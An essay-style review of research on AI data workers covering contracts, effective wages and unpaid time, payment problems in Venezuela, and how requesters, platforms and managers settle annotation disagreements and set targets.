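Tubaro and colleagues argue that data workers are disadvantaged because they are excluded from the resources of the lead company, the firm that owns the AI product, and that this exclusion "hurts all data workers however classified". Much of the early research assumed instead that data workers fare badly because platforms deny them employment contracts. Their argument draws on relational inequality theory, which explains earnings partly by the claims that people can make inside an organisation. An engineer at the lead company can press for a share of its profits, while an annotator at a contractor helps to create those profits but can bargain only with the contractor, which has little money and several competitors. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) repeats the argument and calls the focus on employment status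 too narrow.

Companies at the top of the chain may be able to pay more for annotation. It made up between 1 and 5 per cent of the cost of the canteen start-up's AI projects, so doubling what the start-up paid for it would have raised the total by at most 5 per cent. The Malagasy employees had contracts but still faced low pay, late payment and wages that lagged behind inflation.

Evidence from Kenya is similar. In a questionnaire the moderators' union conducted for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, 15 of the 63 people who gave the length of their contract had worked on contracts of less than three months, and seven had no contract. Fourteen of the 15 had worked for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. Of the 58 people who answered a question about pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, below the national average of $590. The sample was far from representative, but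 the answers show that formal employment in the industry can be short and poorly paid.

All this supports the claim that a contract is not enough. The stronger claim that the missing contract isn't the source of the disadvantage is hard to reconcile with the team's own findings. In Madagascar, most employees of formal companies had better wages and social protection than people in the informal sector. Exclusion from the French companies' profits cannot account for this gap, because workers in both groups were equally far from those profits. Nor can it explain why contractors distribute the money they receive so unequally. According to Le Ludec and Cornet, team supervisors, most of them also Malagasy, earned eight to ten times as much as the annotators.

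Studies of other companies also find that employment has some benefits. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an interview study of annotation companies in India, found that employees had access to pensions and insurance that platform workers lacked, although they remained anxious about their jobs and performance. *Networked but commodified*, a 2019 study by Alex Wood and colleagues of platform workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, more directly identifies the absence of labour rights as the reason workers had limited access to healthcare and no protection from swings in the market. These workers had networks of people they trusted, which helped them get the work done but could not replace legal protection.

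Tubaro uses Argentina to show that employment status is too narrow a lens, but the case can also be read as evidence that employment contracts protect data workers. She finds conditions much more constraining in Madagascar, where data workers have contracts, than in Argentina, where platform workers have none. But many of the Argentinians could do unprotected work because they had another job. Tubaro points out that their local employers, which had nothing to do with AI, were in effect providing the security that the platforms did not.

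Pay and security probably have partly different causes. A contract makes income steadier and can bring insurance, while pay depends more on what the client will spend, how many contractors are competing and what other work is available nearby. Malagasy data workers earned about as much as others in the local outsourcing sector, which suggests that the local labour market strongly influences pay. Tubaro and colleagues could reply that call-centre staff are also excluded from their clients' profits.

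To test the stronger claim properly, researchers would need to study data workers who are not excluded from the lead company. Every group in the study works outside it, so comparing them cannot show that exclusion causes the harm. It would count heavily against the claim if annotators on a technology company's own payroll were as badly off as a contractor's staff doing the same tasks in the same city. It would also count heavily against the claim if a change in the law made platform workers employees and substantially raised their pay and security, but left them just as excluded from the lead company. The claim would gain support if a client raised its rates and conditions improved for employees and freelancers alike.

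The existing cases cannot replace such a test, because they differ in country, type of firm, year and method all at once. Tubaro and colleagues surveyed home workers in Venezuela online and did most of the Madagascar fieldwork in person, at companies. The French answers came from one platform and predate the pandemic. A difference between a French and a Malagasy worker could therefore come from any of these four factors.

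The dispute affects the choice of remedy. Classifying platform workers as employees makes sense if the main problem is the missing contract, but if it is exclusion, reclassification would do nothing for a Malagasy annotator who already has a contract. Tubaro and colleagues therefore also want laws like France's due diligence legislation, which makes large companies answerable for labour and human rights throughout their supply chains, although it would need adapting to reach small AI start-ups. An Egyptian working on Clickworker could benefit from both remedies. Egypt's 2025 labour law keeps the traditional definitions of employer and employee, which leaves platform workers without a guaranteed minimum wage or a way to settle disputes.

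## Pay and unpaid time

Minimum-wage laws put a price on an hour, whereas platforms usually pay a piece rate, a fixed sum for each task the requester accepts. Comparing the two requires a count of all the hours behind the money. That includes unpaid time, which workers spend finding tasks, training, qualifying, waiting or redoing work without pay. Dividing what the worker finally receives by all those hours gives the effective hourly wage:

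effective hourly wage = (accepted tasks × piece rate − fees) ÷ (paid time + unpaid time)

In an invented example, a worker does 60 tasks at 5 cents each in 40 minutes. That would earn her $3.00, or $4.50 an hour, but she also spends 20 minutes searching for the tasks, which lowers her rate to $3.00 an hour. The requester accepts 90 per cent of her work and pays $2.70. When she withdraws the money, a payment company keeps 5 per cent, leaving her about $2.57. Searching reduces her hourly pay by $1.50, rejection by 30 cents and the fee by about 13 cents.

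The requester in this example could honestly believe that the job paid $4.50 an hour. Some of the American requesters described earlier timed a task and paid their local minimum wage for that time. By the same arithmetic, their workers earned less than the minimum wage for each hour they actually spent.

### Wages on Mechanical Turk, 2014–2017

The most detailed measurements of effective wages come from Mechanical Turk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser plug-in, which workers chose to install, to record when they accepted, submitted or gave up each task. The data cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and about 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

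The median is about $2 an hour, though the exact figure depends on what counts as working time. People often accepted several tasks at once, before anyone else could take them, and the $1.77 median includes the time each task spent in the queue. Counting overlapping time only once raises the median to $2.11, and also counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowers it to $1.99.

Most of the unpaid time the researchers measured went on "returned" tasks, which workers started but never submitted. These made up 13 per cent of tasks and nearly a third of the hours. The plug-in could not record why people gave up, though unclear instructions or a broken page are likely reasons. The share of hours is probably too high. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a small number of very long ones account for most of the time, and in some of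 those the worker may have left a tab open. Hara and colleagues removed extreme durations from the submitted tasks but not from the returned ones. However, they also left out some unpaid time, such as half an hour spent looking for decent work, because they counted the time between tasks only when the gap was a minute or less.

Wages were low even though the average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed work. Requesters who paid little posted far more work, and one requester alone accounted for more than 400,000 of the tasks. A researcher who paid well for a single survey would have barely changed what a typical worker earned.

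### Searching, waiting and qualifying

Later estimates of unpaid time are also high. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on how to document annotation, cites one report of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. It also cites a study of Mechanical Turk in which counting unpaid work lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who averaged 22.7 hours a week on the platform, 7.8 of them unpaid, or just over half an hour of unpaid work for each paid hour.

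Workers search for so long because good tasks disappear quickly. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk in Michigan, recalled that she and others left their computers on overnight and started work at 3 am when a well-paid task appeared. Her account comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

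The respondents worked for 28 intermediaries, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and about four-fifths of them were employees. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. The report's annual figure of $22,620 assumes 52 paid weeks. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when there were no tasks. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce hourly pay from $15 to about $11.76.

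Unpaid training and tests add to this. Of the independent contractors, 56 per cent had trained without pay, compared with 10 per cent of the full-time employees. A WeLocalize worker in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Just over half of all respondents were not paid for the tests that qualify people for a project. Someone who had worked for Outlier and other platforms pointed out that a person can pass such a test and then get no work. In the invented example, an hour-long unpaid test before the first task would halve the effective wage for the first two hours, but it would matter much less to someone who then got six months of work.

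The union has a stake in these results, since GlobalLogic workers were campaigning with it for better pay at the time. It tested the questionnaire on its own members and found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints are probably over-represented. Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent, with the share of contractors given as 19 per cent in one place and 23 in another. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to American data workers in general. The detailed accounts of unpaid waiting and training are more useful, particularly because many came from employees, whom one might expect the law to protect from both.

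### Rejected work and lost accounts

On Mechanical Turk, requesters rejected only 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues could see. But each rejection lowered the worker's approval rating, and many requesters excluded anyone below a threshold, such as 99 per cent. A worker with 1,000 completed tasks falls below that threshold at the eleventh rejection and may then lose access to tasks worth far more than the eleven. Hara and colleagues suggest that some workers may have returned tasks they had doubts about to protect their rating. If so, the rejection rate understates the effect of rejection, because it leaves out the unpaid time spent on those returned tasks.

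Work can also go unpaid when it exceeds a time limit. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks that expired after an hour, with no pay for anyone still working on them. In one project, workers had two hours to provoke an AI model into breaking its rules and earned nothing if they failed, however skilful their attempts. A Telus worker said a video review took ten minutes but the company paid for only the five it had allotted.

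Nearly a third of the survey's respondents had had an account suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker, whose notice cited unspecified "community guidelines", got what looked like an automated reply from the support team and was out of work for three months, until a friendly manager intervened. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account and nobody had checked. Another respondent knew of someone who had nearly $1,000 in an account when it was suspended and waited two years to regain access. According to Pawloski, platforms say they keep their reasons vague so that scammers cannot learn to avoid detection, but she thinks honest workers should still be told why they have lost their livelihood.

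When Mechanical Turk closed, everyone lost access to new work at once. Kauffman reports that Amazon showed its closure banner to only a fraction of workers and that the news reached the press on 25 August, five weeks before the end. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject work already submitted, after which Amazon approved whatever was left.

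### Contract terms and powerful clients

A worker who loses $40 to unfair rejections is unlikely to sue alone, but thousands of workers with the same complaint might sue together. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), which mapped 30 intermediaries from public sources, found that some contracts make workers give up the right to collective legal action.

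Fairwork (2025), a project that scores online platforms on their treatment of workers, found evidence that seven platforms ensured payment for completed work and that eight let workers appeal against penalties such as deactivation. For most of the platforms, it found no policy guaranteeing all workers the local minimum wage, and no evidence that contracts were fair and left workers free to seek reasonable legal redress. Some of those platforms may have had better practices than they could document.

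SOMO focuses more on who has the power to change these terms. It found that one client sometimes provides 14 to 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue, which makes it hard for the intermediary to ask for more money. In 2023 American workers on Appen's project for Google won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, which had supplied about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Nobody has published the number of self-employed workers who lost tasks. Google said it wanted greater efficiency, and the timing does not prove that it left because of the pay rise, but the loss of the contract might well make other intermediaries more reluctant to raise pay.

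Amazon screens the data-work companies it recommends to its cloud customers for cybersecurity and checks whether the companies' employees sign non-disclosure agreements. SOMO found no indication that Amazon also checks labour conditions.

### Getting paid in Venezuela

The 5 per cent fee in the invented example simplifies a process that can have several steps. Posada (2024) studied this process in *Deeply Embedded Wages*, interviewing 38 Venezuelan data workers between February and August 2021 and four of them again in November 2022. The workers used three platforms, which Posada refers to by pseudonyms. All three paid in dollars or in a digital currency tied to the dollar, while many local shops took only bolivars.

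The platform Tasksource paid workers in AirUSD, a currency that exists only within the payment service AirTM. To spend it, workers had to find another AirTM user willing to exchange it for another currency, and AirTM took 1.25 per cent. They might then move the money to a cheaper electronic wallet and sell it to a local broker for bolivars, losing a little more. The other two platforms paid through PayPal. In June 2021, PayPal's fee for transferring money out started at 0.89 per cent and exceeded 5 per cent on a transfer of $100.

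Workers worried about fraud, so they looked for trustworthy brokers in private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Some group administrators charged for membership. The payment services required identity documents. Andrés, one of the interviewees, had no passport and received his pay through a wallet in his cousin's name, so getting paid depended on his cousin as well as on the requester's approval. Another interviewee, Eduardo, put $50, about half a month's earnings, into cryptocurrencies. The investment doubled and then lost value when the market fell in mid-2021.

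Despite these problems, digital dollars protected workers from larger losses as the bolivar fell. Katherine, a data worker in the state of Miranda, explained that a dollar worth 2,800 bolivars at 9 a.m. could cost 3,000 by 1 p.m. Someone paid in bolivars at 9 a.m. would have lost nearly 7 per cent of the money's dollar value in those four hours, several times AirTM's commission. Posada accepts that workers gained a stable currency and a way to save, but objects that the payment companies alone set the fees and rules, and that workers carry the risk when something goes wrong.

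### What the same rate is worth

A 5-cent task pays French and Venezuelan workers the same amount, but their circumstances are very different. Most of the French workers had another job, so they could ignore a badly paid task, or stop doing tasks for a month, and still pay the rent. For a Venezuelan household that lived on dollars earned on the platform, a rejected batch of work could mean less food that week.

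Enrique, whom Posada interviewed in 2021, lived with his wife, mother and aunt. Each of the three women received about the minimum wage or an equivalent pension, seven million bolivars a month, then worth a little over $2. He estimated that food alone cost about $50 a week. At the invented example's rate of $2.57 an hour, he would need 19.5 hours to earn that, if there were enough tasks. His need for the money would also give him good reason to accept work that a French teacher with a spare evening would turn down.

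Workers on the same platforms earn different amounts depending on where they live. In the International Labour Organization survey that Tubaro and colleagues use, average hourly earnings were $1.33 in Africa, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $4.70 in North America. This is partly because more people compete for tasks in poorer countries, and partly because clients reserve some of the best-paid tasks for speakers of certain languages or residents of certain countries, most often in North America. The gap could therefore exist even if each task paid the same worldwide.

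### Is pay above local wages fair?

Appen and Scale AI told SOMO that they meet local minimum wages. This reply rests on a more general argument that pay is fair if it is higher than what workers could otherwise earn nearby. On this view, nobody forces workers to take the work, and a company that had to pay Californian wages might hire Californians instead.

The Venezuelan interviews support this argument. Eduardo earned about $100 a month, more than forty times the minimum wage that Enrique described. Juan, another interviewee, had worked days of up to 14 hours on a farm in Colombia and much preferred data work at home, where he could set his own hours. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* also describes platform income in Venezuela as higher and more stable than income from local jobs, because it comes in hard currency.

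Critics reply that local wages are the wrong measure. When an economy collapses, local wages collapse too, so an unchanged piece rate looks generous by comparison. Yet Eduardo's $100 would have covered less than half of what Enrique's household needed for food. Tubaro and colleagues draw on Selwyn, who studies global supply chains and argues that wages in poorer countries are low because firms in richer ones pay less than people need to live on, not because the workers produce less. On this view, a fair wage has to cover a decent living, whatever other local employers pay.

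Another objection is that comparing hourly rates ignores how much income varies. Suppose a platform worker earns $180 one month and $20 the next, while a local job pays a steady $90. The platform pays more on average, but a family that needs $80 a month for food and has no savings will go hungry every other month. Payment in dollars protects this worker from inflation but not from empty task lists or suspensions. Hourly comparisons can also mislead when people work few hours, as the low monthly totals in Egypt showed.

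The comparison with local wages is a good argument against boycotting data work, since people like Eduardo would be worse off without it. It is a much weaker argument that current pay is fair, because a deal can benefit both sides and still give nearly all of the gain to one of them.

Platforms could also make incomes steadier. Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks tried this in Venezuela between March 2020 and April 2021 with a scheme that offered training and a minimum hourly wage (Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, *How do platforms pay data workers?*). When a task takes longer than expected, a company that guarantees an hourly wage bears at least some of the cost, which would fall entirely on the worker under a piece rate.

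## Who decides what a label means

A requester who pays only for accepted work has to decide which labels to accept. Some mistakes are obvious from the photograph, such as a lamp post labelled as a pedestrian. But careful people also disagree about labels, because the photograph alone doesn't always determine the category. For example, whether a man pushing a bicycle should count as a pedestrian depends on what the driving system has to do when it encounters him.

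In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) list what can go wrong with a label. An error is a failure to follow the instructions, such as clicking "cyclist" by accident. If the instructions do not mention people pushing bicycles, they are ambiguous. If a person is only a blur in the rain, the task is impossible because the photograph lacks the information. Deciding whether a post is hateful is subjective because the answer depends partly on the annotator's values and beliefs. Finally, the wrong person or a program may have done the work, as when a worker asks a chatbot to complete a task meant to find out what people prefer. Retraining annotators reduces errors, but ambiguous instructions need rewriting, and training cannot supply information missing from a photograph.

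Annotators use judgement when the instructions and the data leave more than one reasonable answer. Bias is a consistent tilt across many labels. It can come from an annotator who, for example, marks posts in one dialect as rude more often than similar posts in another. It can also come from the instructions, in which case an annotator who follows them perfectly will still produce biased labels.

### American categories in Venezuela

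Miceli and Posada looked for this kind of bias in requesters' instructions. They studied the outsourcing company in Buenos Aires in person in May and June 2019 and online from August 2020 to February 2021. They did their Venezuelan research online between July 2020 and June 2021, and began by signing up to three platforms and doing tasks themselves. They then compared the instructions with what they heard in interviews.

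The "dispositif" of their title is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of rules, habits and equipment that together make one way of seeing things seem natural. A prison's regulations, guards' routines and walls are an example. For Miceli and Posada, the arrangement in data work includes the written instructions, the way people deal with them, and the software and scores that make workers follow them. They argue that this arrangement makes the requester's view of the data look like a plain description of it.

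Many of the examples are small. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" all came from the US Postal Service. Yolima, a Venezuelan worker, made most of her mistakes when labelling parts of the bathroom, because the platform used a different label for what she called a shower.

The same mismatch matters more when the task is to classify people. In one face recognition task, workers had to label the race of each person in a set of images as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous. These categories made no sense to many of the Latin American interviewees. A Black Venezuelan, for example, is Latin American but not African American, and workers could choose only one label. They could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race, so they had no way to record that they thought the question itself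 was a bad one.

Gonzalo, who worked on the platform that Miceli and Posada call Workerhub, had trouble with a task on hateful posts. He said the instructions gave simple examples, but the real posts were harder and he had to interpret the context himself. He thought a Latin American would read "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but that the requesters would not and would mark his answer as wrong. The definition in one Workerhub task on hate speech covers negativity towards a group because of a protected attribute, which seems to include his example. If Gonzalo's task used a similar definition, he may have read the rule correctly and still expected to be marked wrong, because he could not see the answers that the requester would compare with his.

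### How a different reading becomes an error

Several of the documents contain warnings that the requester will ban and refuse to pay workers who give poor answers. The platforms' software then scores the work in three ways. It shows a worker the same item again after some time and treats a changed answer as spam. For items that already have a label, it compares the worker's answer with that label. It also compares workers' answers with one another and treats the most common one as correct, though Miceli and Posada base this last point on interviews and on earlier research into Mechanical Turk.

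Suppose a worker in Caracas sorts 200 posts into "hateful" and "not hateful" at 2 cents each, for a total of $4.00. Twenty of them are hidden test posts that the requester has already labelled, and the software rejects the whole batch if she matches fewer than 18 of those labels. Three of the test posts are insults to Latin Americans that the requester has labelled "not hateful". She marks these three as hateful and matches the requester on the other 17, so she earns nothing. If she had given the requester's answer on just one of the three, she would have earned the full $4.00.

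An annotator who labels three posts hateful when the requester's answer is "not hateful" gets the same score as someone who was tired and clicked the wrong button three times. She also cannot easily switch to the requester's answer partway through the batch, because if the software shows her an earlier post again, her new answer will contradict her old one and count as spam. Next time she will probably mark all such posts "not hateful" from the start. Her accuracy will then be 100 per cent, and the requester will have no sign that anyone disagreed.

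Comparing workers with one another can have the same effect without any test posts. If five people label a post and two call it hateful, the dataset records only the majority label, "not hateful", and the two who disagreed lose points. Workers therefore have a good reason to share guides to the expected answers.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020–2025 and found similar problems well beyond these platforms. It reports that the threat of non-payment leads workers in poorer countries to guess what the requester wants instead of giving their own interpretation. It also describes an experimental system that lets a developer choose the make-up of a "jury" of annotators. Changing the jury altered 14 per cent of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. In some newer tasks, workers only check a label that software suggests, and the review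 finds that people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion instead of doing the extra work of disagreeing.

The review is better evidence that these problems recur than of how common they are. Its search terms included "invisible work" and "epistemic justice", which favour papers concerned with how the industry treats workers' knowledge. Posada also co-wrote the review, so it is not fully independent of the Venezuelan research.

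### Asking the client in Buenos Aires and Sofia

Annotators on a salary also deferred to clients, so fear of losing pay for a task cannot fully explain why annotators defer. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed the Buenos Aires company in June 2019 and a smaller one in Sofia, Bulgaria, that July, and conducted 24 interviews. The Argentine annotators had a regular wage, while most of those in Sofia were freelancers paid by the picture. At both companies, annotators usually took their doubts to a superior instead of settling them among themselves. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer who could not answer a question asked the team leader, who asked the quality analysts, who asked the client.

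Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered a project in which she had felt sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She concluded that she had "been wrong all along". Her account does not show whether her interpretation was wrong or the client preferred another reasonable one.

Annotators at a company in Sofia labelled faces for a client, in what looked like private phone pictures, by sex, age group and ethnicity. The choices for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98 per cent of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, which had no category of its own. Ali, who managed the project, said that nobody had asked him a question about it. He zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said "Everything is clear!" when the interviewer asked how anyone could tell whether a person was over 65.

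The researchers explain Ali's confidence with Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that people then accept as natural. Language may also explain it, because Ali gave the interview in fairly basic English and the researchers say that some interviewees simplified their answers when they lacked the words. An intern at the company also thought that some staff lacked the vocabulary to explain categories such as race and gender to the refugees.

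In one Argentine project, the annotators chose the categories themselves. A large local company wanted the vehicles entering a petrol station counted from video, and it gave several outsourcing companies the same test before choosing one. The team began by counting everything, lost track, and agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then they wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Their employer could lose the contract if the client disliked their categories. Nati, the quality analyst, explained how they decided: "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

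Miceli and her co-authors show that the client's view usually prevailed at these two companies. They argue that researchers should look at whoever writes the categories, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. Their later study with Posada reuses some of the 2019 fieldwork, and Elisabeth and Nati appear in both, so the two publications are not independent evidence about Argentina.

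### The case for uniform instructions

Requesters have good reasons to want everyone to follow the same rules. If half of the petrol-station team count SUVs as cars and half do not, the totals from two videos are not comparable, and a model trained on the data learns an inconsistent definition of "car". The founder of the Sofia company similarly said that two people looking at a photograph of a damaged car may trace the same scratch differently or disagree about how serious it is. Inconsistency can also be dangerous. Cecilia, a Venezuelan worker, recalled her platform explaining that a self-driving car might fail to recognise a police car if she labelled it as an ordinary one.

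Several annotators at the two companies said that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier, particularly when deadlines were short. The petrol-station team found the lack of guidance stressful.

In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who prepared data for computer vision. They found that workers brought their own perspectives on identity into both collecting and annotating images, and that social biases could result when the client's instructions did not address identity. This qualifies the findings from Argentina and Bulgaria, where instructions seemed to leave little room for workers' own perspectives.

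Miceli and Posada think the American race labels follow the groups that US law protects from discrimination. This suggests that requesters wanted to reduce their legal risk, although the researchers inferred that motive from the documents. A company does need labels that match those groups to check whether its software treats them equally. Miceli and Posada also point out that the labels overlook caste and economic class, which US law does not protect.

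Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to decide when a requester may fairly overrule an annotator. He writes about training chatbots, but his distinctions also apply to Gonzalo's task. If a requester wants annotators to apply its policy to more posts than its staff can read, it can reasonably correct labels it disagrees with and test workers against its own answers. If it wants evidence about the world, such as whether Latin Americans find a sentence hateful, Gonzalo's answer is part of that evidence, and marking it wrong defeats the purpose of asking him. In Coyne's third model, annotators have some authority to decide how a system should behave, much like a jury, but he thinks this requires a representative group and the developer's consent.

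Requesters do not always make clear whether they want a worker's own opinion or the label that best fits the company's policy. In one document that Miceli and Posada collected, the requester told workers "We value your individual opinion" and then threatened to ban those who gave low-quality answers. Asking for the label that best fits the policy would at least have been honest about whose opinion counted. Even then, a requester's right to change a label does not settle whether it should pay for the worker's original answer, because the worker in Caracas spent the same time on her 200 posts whether or not the requester agreed with her about three of them.

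### Why managers keep chasing agreement

People who run annotation projects often know that agreement between annotators is a poor test of whether labels are right. In November and December 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in North America, all of whom had annotated data and nine of whom had also managed projects. Most measured agreement between their annotators and tried to raise it, partly because reviewers of academic papers expect it, but several said that high agreement does not make the labels correct. Three believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but had to choose a single label for each because the next stage of their project required one.

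One interviewee's team had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The annotators found it hard to agree when they labelled every sentence, so the team switched to labelling longer exchanges, and agreement improved. But a remark about a woman's sexual behaviour made three times in an exchange now counted only once. The interviewee knew this was a loss, because repetition can affect how listeners see someone.

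This is a small group, and a company with a product to launch may care less about such losses. Dean, an engineer at a German computer vision company, told Miceli and Posada, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." He said the guidelines came from what his company's clients wanted.

Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on managers who treated low agreement among annotators as the annotators' error and refused to pay many of them. If the instructions were ambiguous, withholding pay would punish annotators for the managers' mistake, and the next group would disagree just as much.

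They suggest letting annotators say that an item is impossible to label, and asking the same person to label some items twice. Of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of research on language technology, only 56 reported using repeat labelling. The Venezuelan platforms already repeated items to catch spam. If the invented worker in Caracas calls the same insult hateful both times and fails the requester's test both times, she is probably not careless. A platform that ran both checks could tell her apart from someone clicking at random.

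### Letting annotators change the categories

*Reimagining Data Work* describes a more ambitious alternative, tried between December 2024 and October 2025. The organisers wanted to collect news articles about feminicide (the killing of women because of their gender) and label them for good and bad reporting. Seventy-nine activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part. The organisers drafted the categories from existing guidelines for reporters, then asked the participants to criticise the draft.

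The first online workshop brought together 50 people working in English, Spanish and Portuguese. They asked for labels on pictures as well as text, and proposed a category for passive sentences that play down the killer's responsibility. The draft's example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", caused a translation problem because participants took it in Spanish as "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have long used to excuse such killings. Participants also could not agree on whether an article should give the exact location of a crime.

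The organisers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people in May 2025, and in English, with 14 in July. The Spanish speakers, most of them from Latin America, agreed on changes. In one discussion they considered how a detail such as "machete blows" can stigmatise people in the Caribbean, and they refined the category for articles that present people as outsiders. The English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to reach practical agreement. The researchers wanted a "tactical consensus", their term for an agreement that is good enough for a particular purpose and context.

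Afterwards, 28 people annotated an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 434 in total, counting an article once for each person who labelled it. They received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they annotated at least five. Even at the maximum of $190 each, pay would have averaged only about $12 per article. People who attended the second round of workshops also received $60, or $100 if they led a discussion.

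The method's main drawback was the time it took. The researchers say a small team could have written the categories alone, sent the articles to a platform and finished in a week, whereas their process took months. Splitting the languages doubled the organising work, and they were still discussing whether they could manage a second workshop in Portuguese. At this pace, labelling 100,000 articles would take a very long time. A requester who needed that many might still use workshops to write the instructions and then have a larger group apply them, though new cases would keep turning up.

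The study describes how the categories improved, but it does not test whether a model trained on the results would work better than one trained on ordinary labels. Unlike most data workers, the participants had chosen a cause they cared about and largely shared the organisers' feminist views. They could also tell the organisers that a category was wrong without risking their wages. In Buenos Aires, annotators with a free choice of categories still tried to guess what the client wanted, and a Venezuelan who loses $4.00 for disagreeing has even more reason to guess. Inviting such workers to criticise the categories would probably achieve little unless the requester also paid them for careful work that it disagreed with.

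## Targets, counting and checking in annotation companies

An annotator on a monthly salary usually gets paid for the day even if a checker disagrees with some of the labels. Annotation companies that pay salaries therefore control speed and accuracy mainly through daily targets, several rounds of checking and records of how long each task takes.

Much of what researchers know about targets, counting and checking in annotation companies comes from India. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Ding Wang, Shantanu Prabhat and Nithya Sambasivan of Google Research interviewed 25 annotators there between December 2020 and July 2021, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. They also interviewed ten people who managed annotation projects in six countries and 12 AI practitioners who used the results. They couldn't visit the offices during the pandemic, so their account of the working day relies on what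 people told them over video calls.

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) adds direct observation. Srravya Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours in two Indian annotation centres between June and August 2022, sitting beside annotators and talking to 30 of them and to 15 team leads and managers. Wang also co-wrote this study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

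### A working day

Most of the annotators Wang and her co-authors interviewed began the day with a meeting or an email about progress. They then corrected the mistakes a quality analyst had found the evening before. Next, their team lead handed out the day's images and explained any changes to the tools or categories, and they labelled until the analyst collected the files. Company laptops blocked unapproved websites. Most companies also prohibited using WhatsApp for work, but annotators often set up groups on it to ask about difficult images.

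New staff generally got about two weeks of training, mostly in how to use the software. Companies also gave a few days' training before each project, but sometimes skipped it when a deadline was close. People who joined a project late learned by watching a colleague. The training left out much of what made annotators quick and accurate. For example, one annotator found on his own that he made fewer mistakes if he looked through a whole folder before labelling the first image.

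Each quality analyst covered four or five annotators and checked every label in every file. A senior analyst then rechecked a random sample, and the project manager did a final check before delivery. By that point about 98 per cent of the labels were usually correct, though three annotators said their companies wanted no errors at all. Scripts could find missing boxes, but finding other faults took a person who knew the software. One tool, for example, shifted boxes out of place just before it crashed.

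Requesters describe similar arrangements. *StarFlow* (2025), a paper on software that turns sketches of workflows into structured files, reports that 24 annotators at an Indian company labelled the data over three months, and that each annotation was reviewed at least three times. *Quality Assured* (2024), which examined checking at several annotation companies, found that annotators typically report to a few experienced checkers, who often train them as well, so an annotator's trainer may later count their mistakes.

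Clients can also decide when people work. At one of the centres Chandhiramowuli visited, about 100 annotators checked bills for shops without tills, where cameras and software track what each shopper takes. Each week, the client told the centre how many people it wanted on each of three shifts. It wanted the most people between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Indian time, when North American shops were busy. Annotators had six days off a month, which might not be consecutive or fall on a weekend.

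### How targets rise

Team leads often based the daily target on earlier projects and the client's deadline. Companies also set it by giving a team a sample of new images and averaging the number each person finished. Some chose one fast, one average and one slow annotator for this test. Annotators had no say in the target, and when it was an average, some of them were bound to struggle to keep up.

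The target went up once most people could meet it. One annotator remembered it rising from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, and finally 65. Over eight hours of labelling, that cuts the time for each image from 16 minutes to less than seven and a half. The quality analysts on her project had to check 250 images a day, or one in just under two minutes. Corrections from the previous day did not count towards the target, so an annotator who spent an hour on them would have about six and a half minutes for each new image.

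One company set the same target for drawing boxes as for semantic segmentation, which involves labelling every pixel and takes far longer, so annotators there preferred the "easy tasks". The annotator whose target reached 65 said there was no formal penalty for missing it, but she still had to complete the unfinished images. Her official hours were nine to six, but she worked 10 or 11 hours when a project was behind. None of the annotators received extra pay for extra hours. Those who consistently met their targets were praised in meetings or emails but got no bonus.

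Under these rules, working faster gives the company evidence that everyone could do more, so annotators have good reason to slow down. Wang and colleagues do not report anyone doing so.

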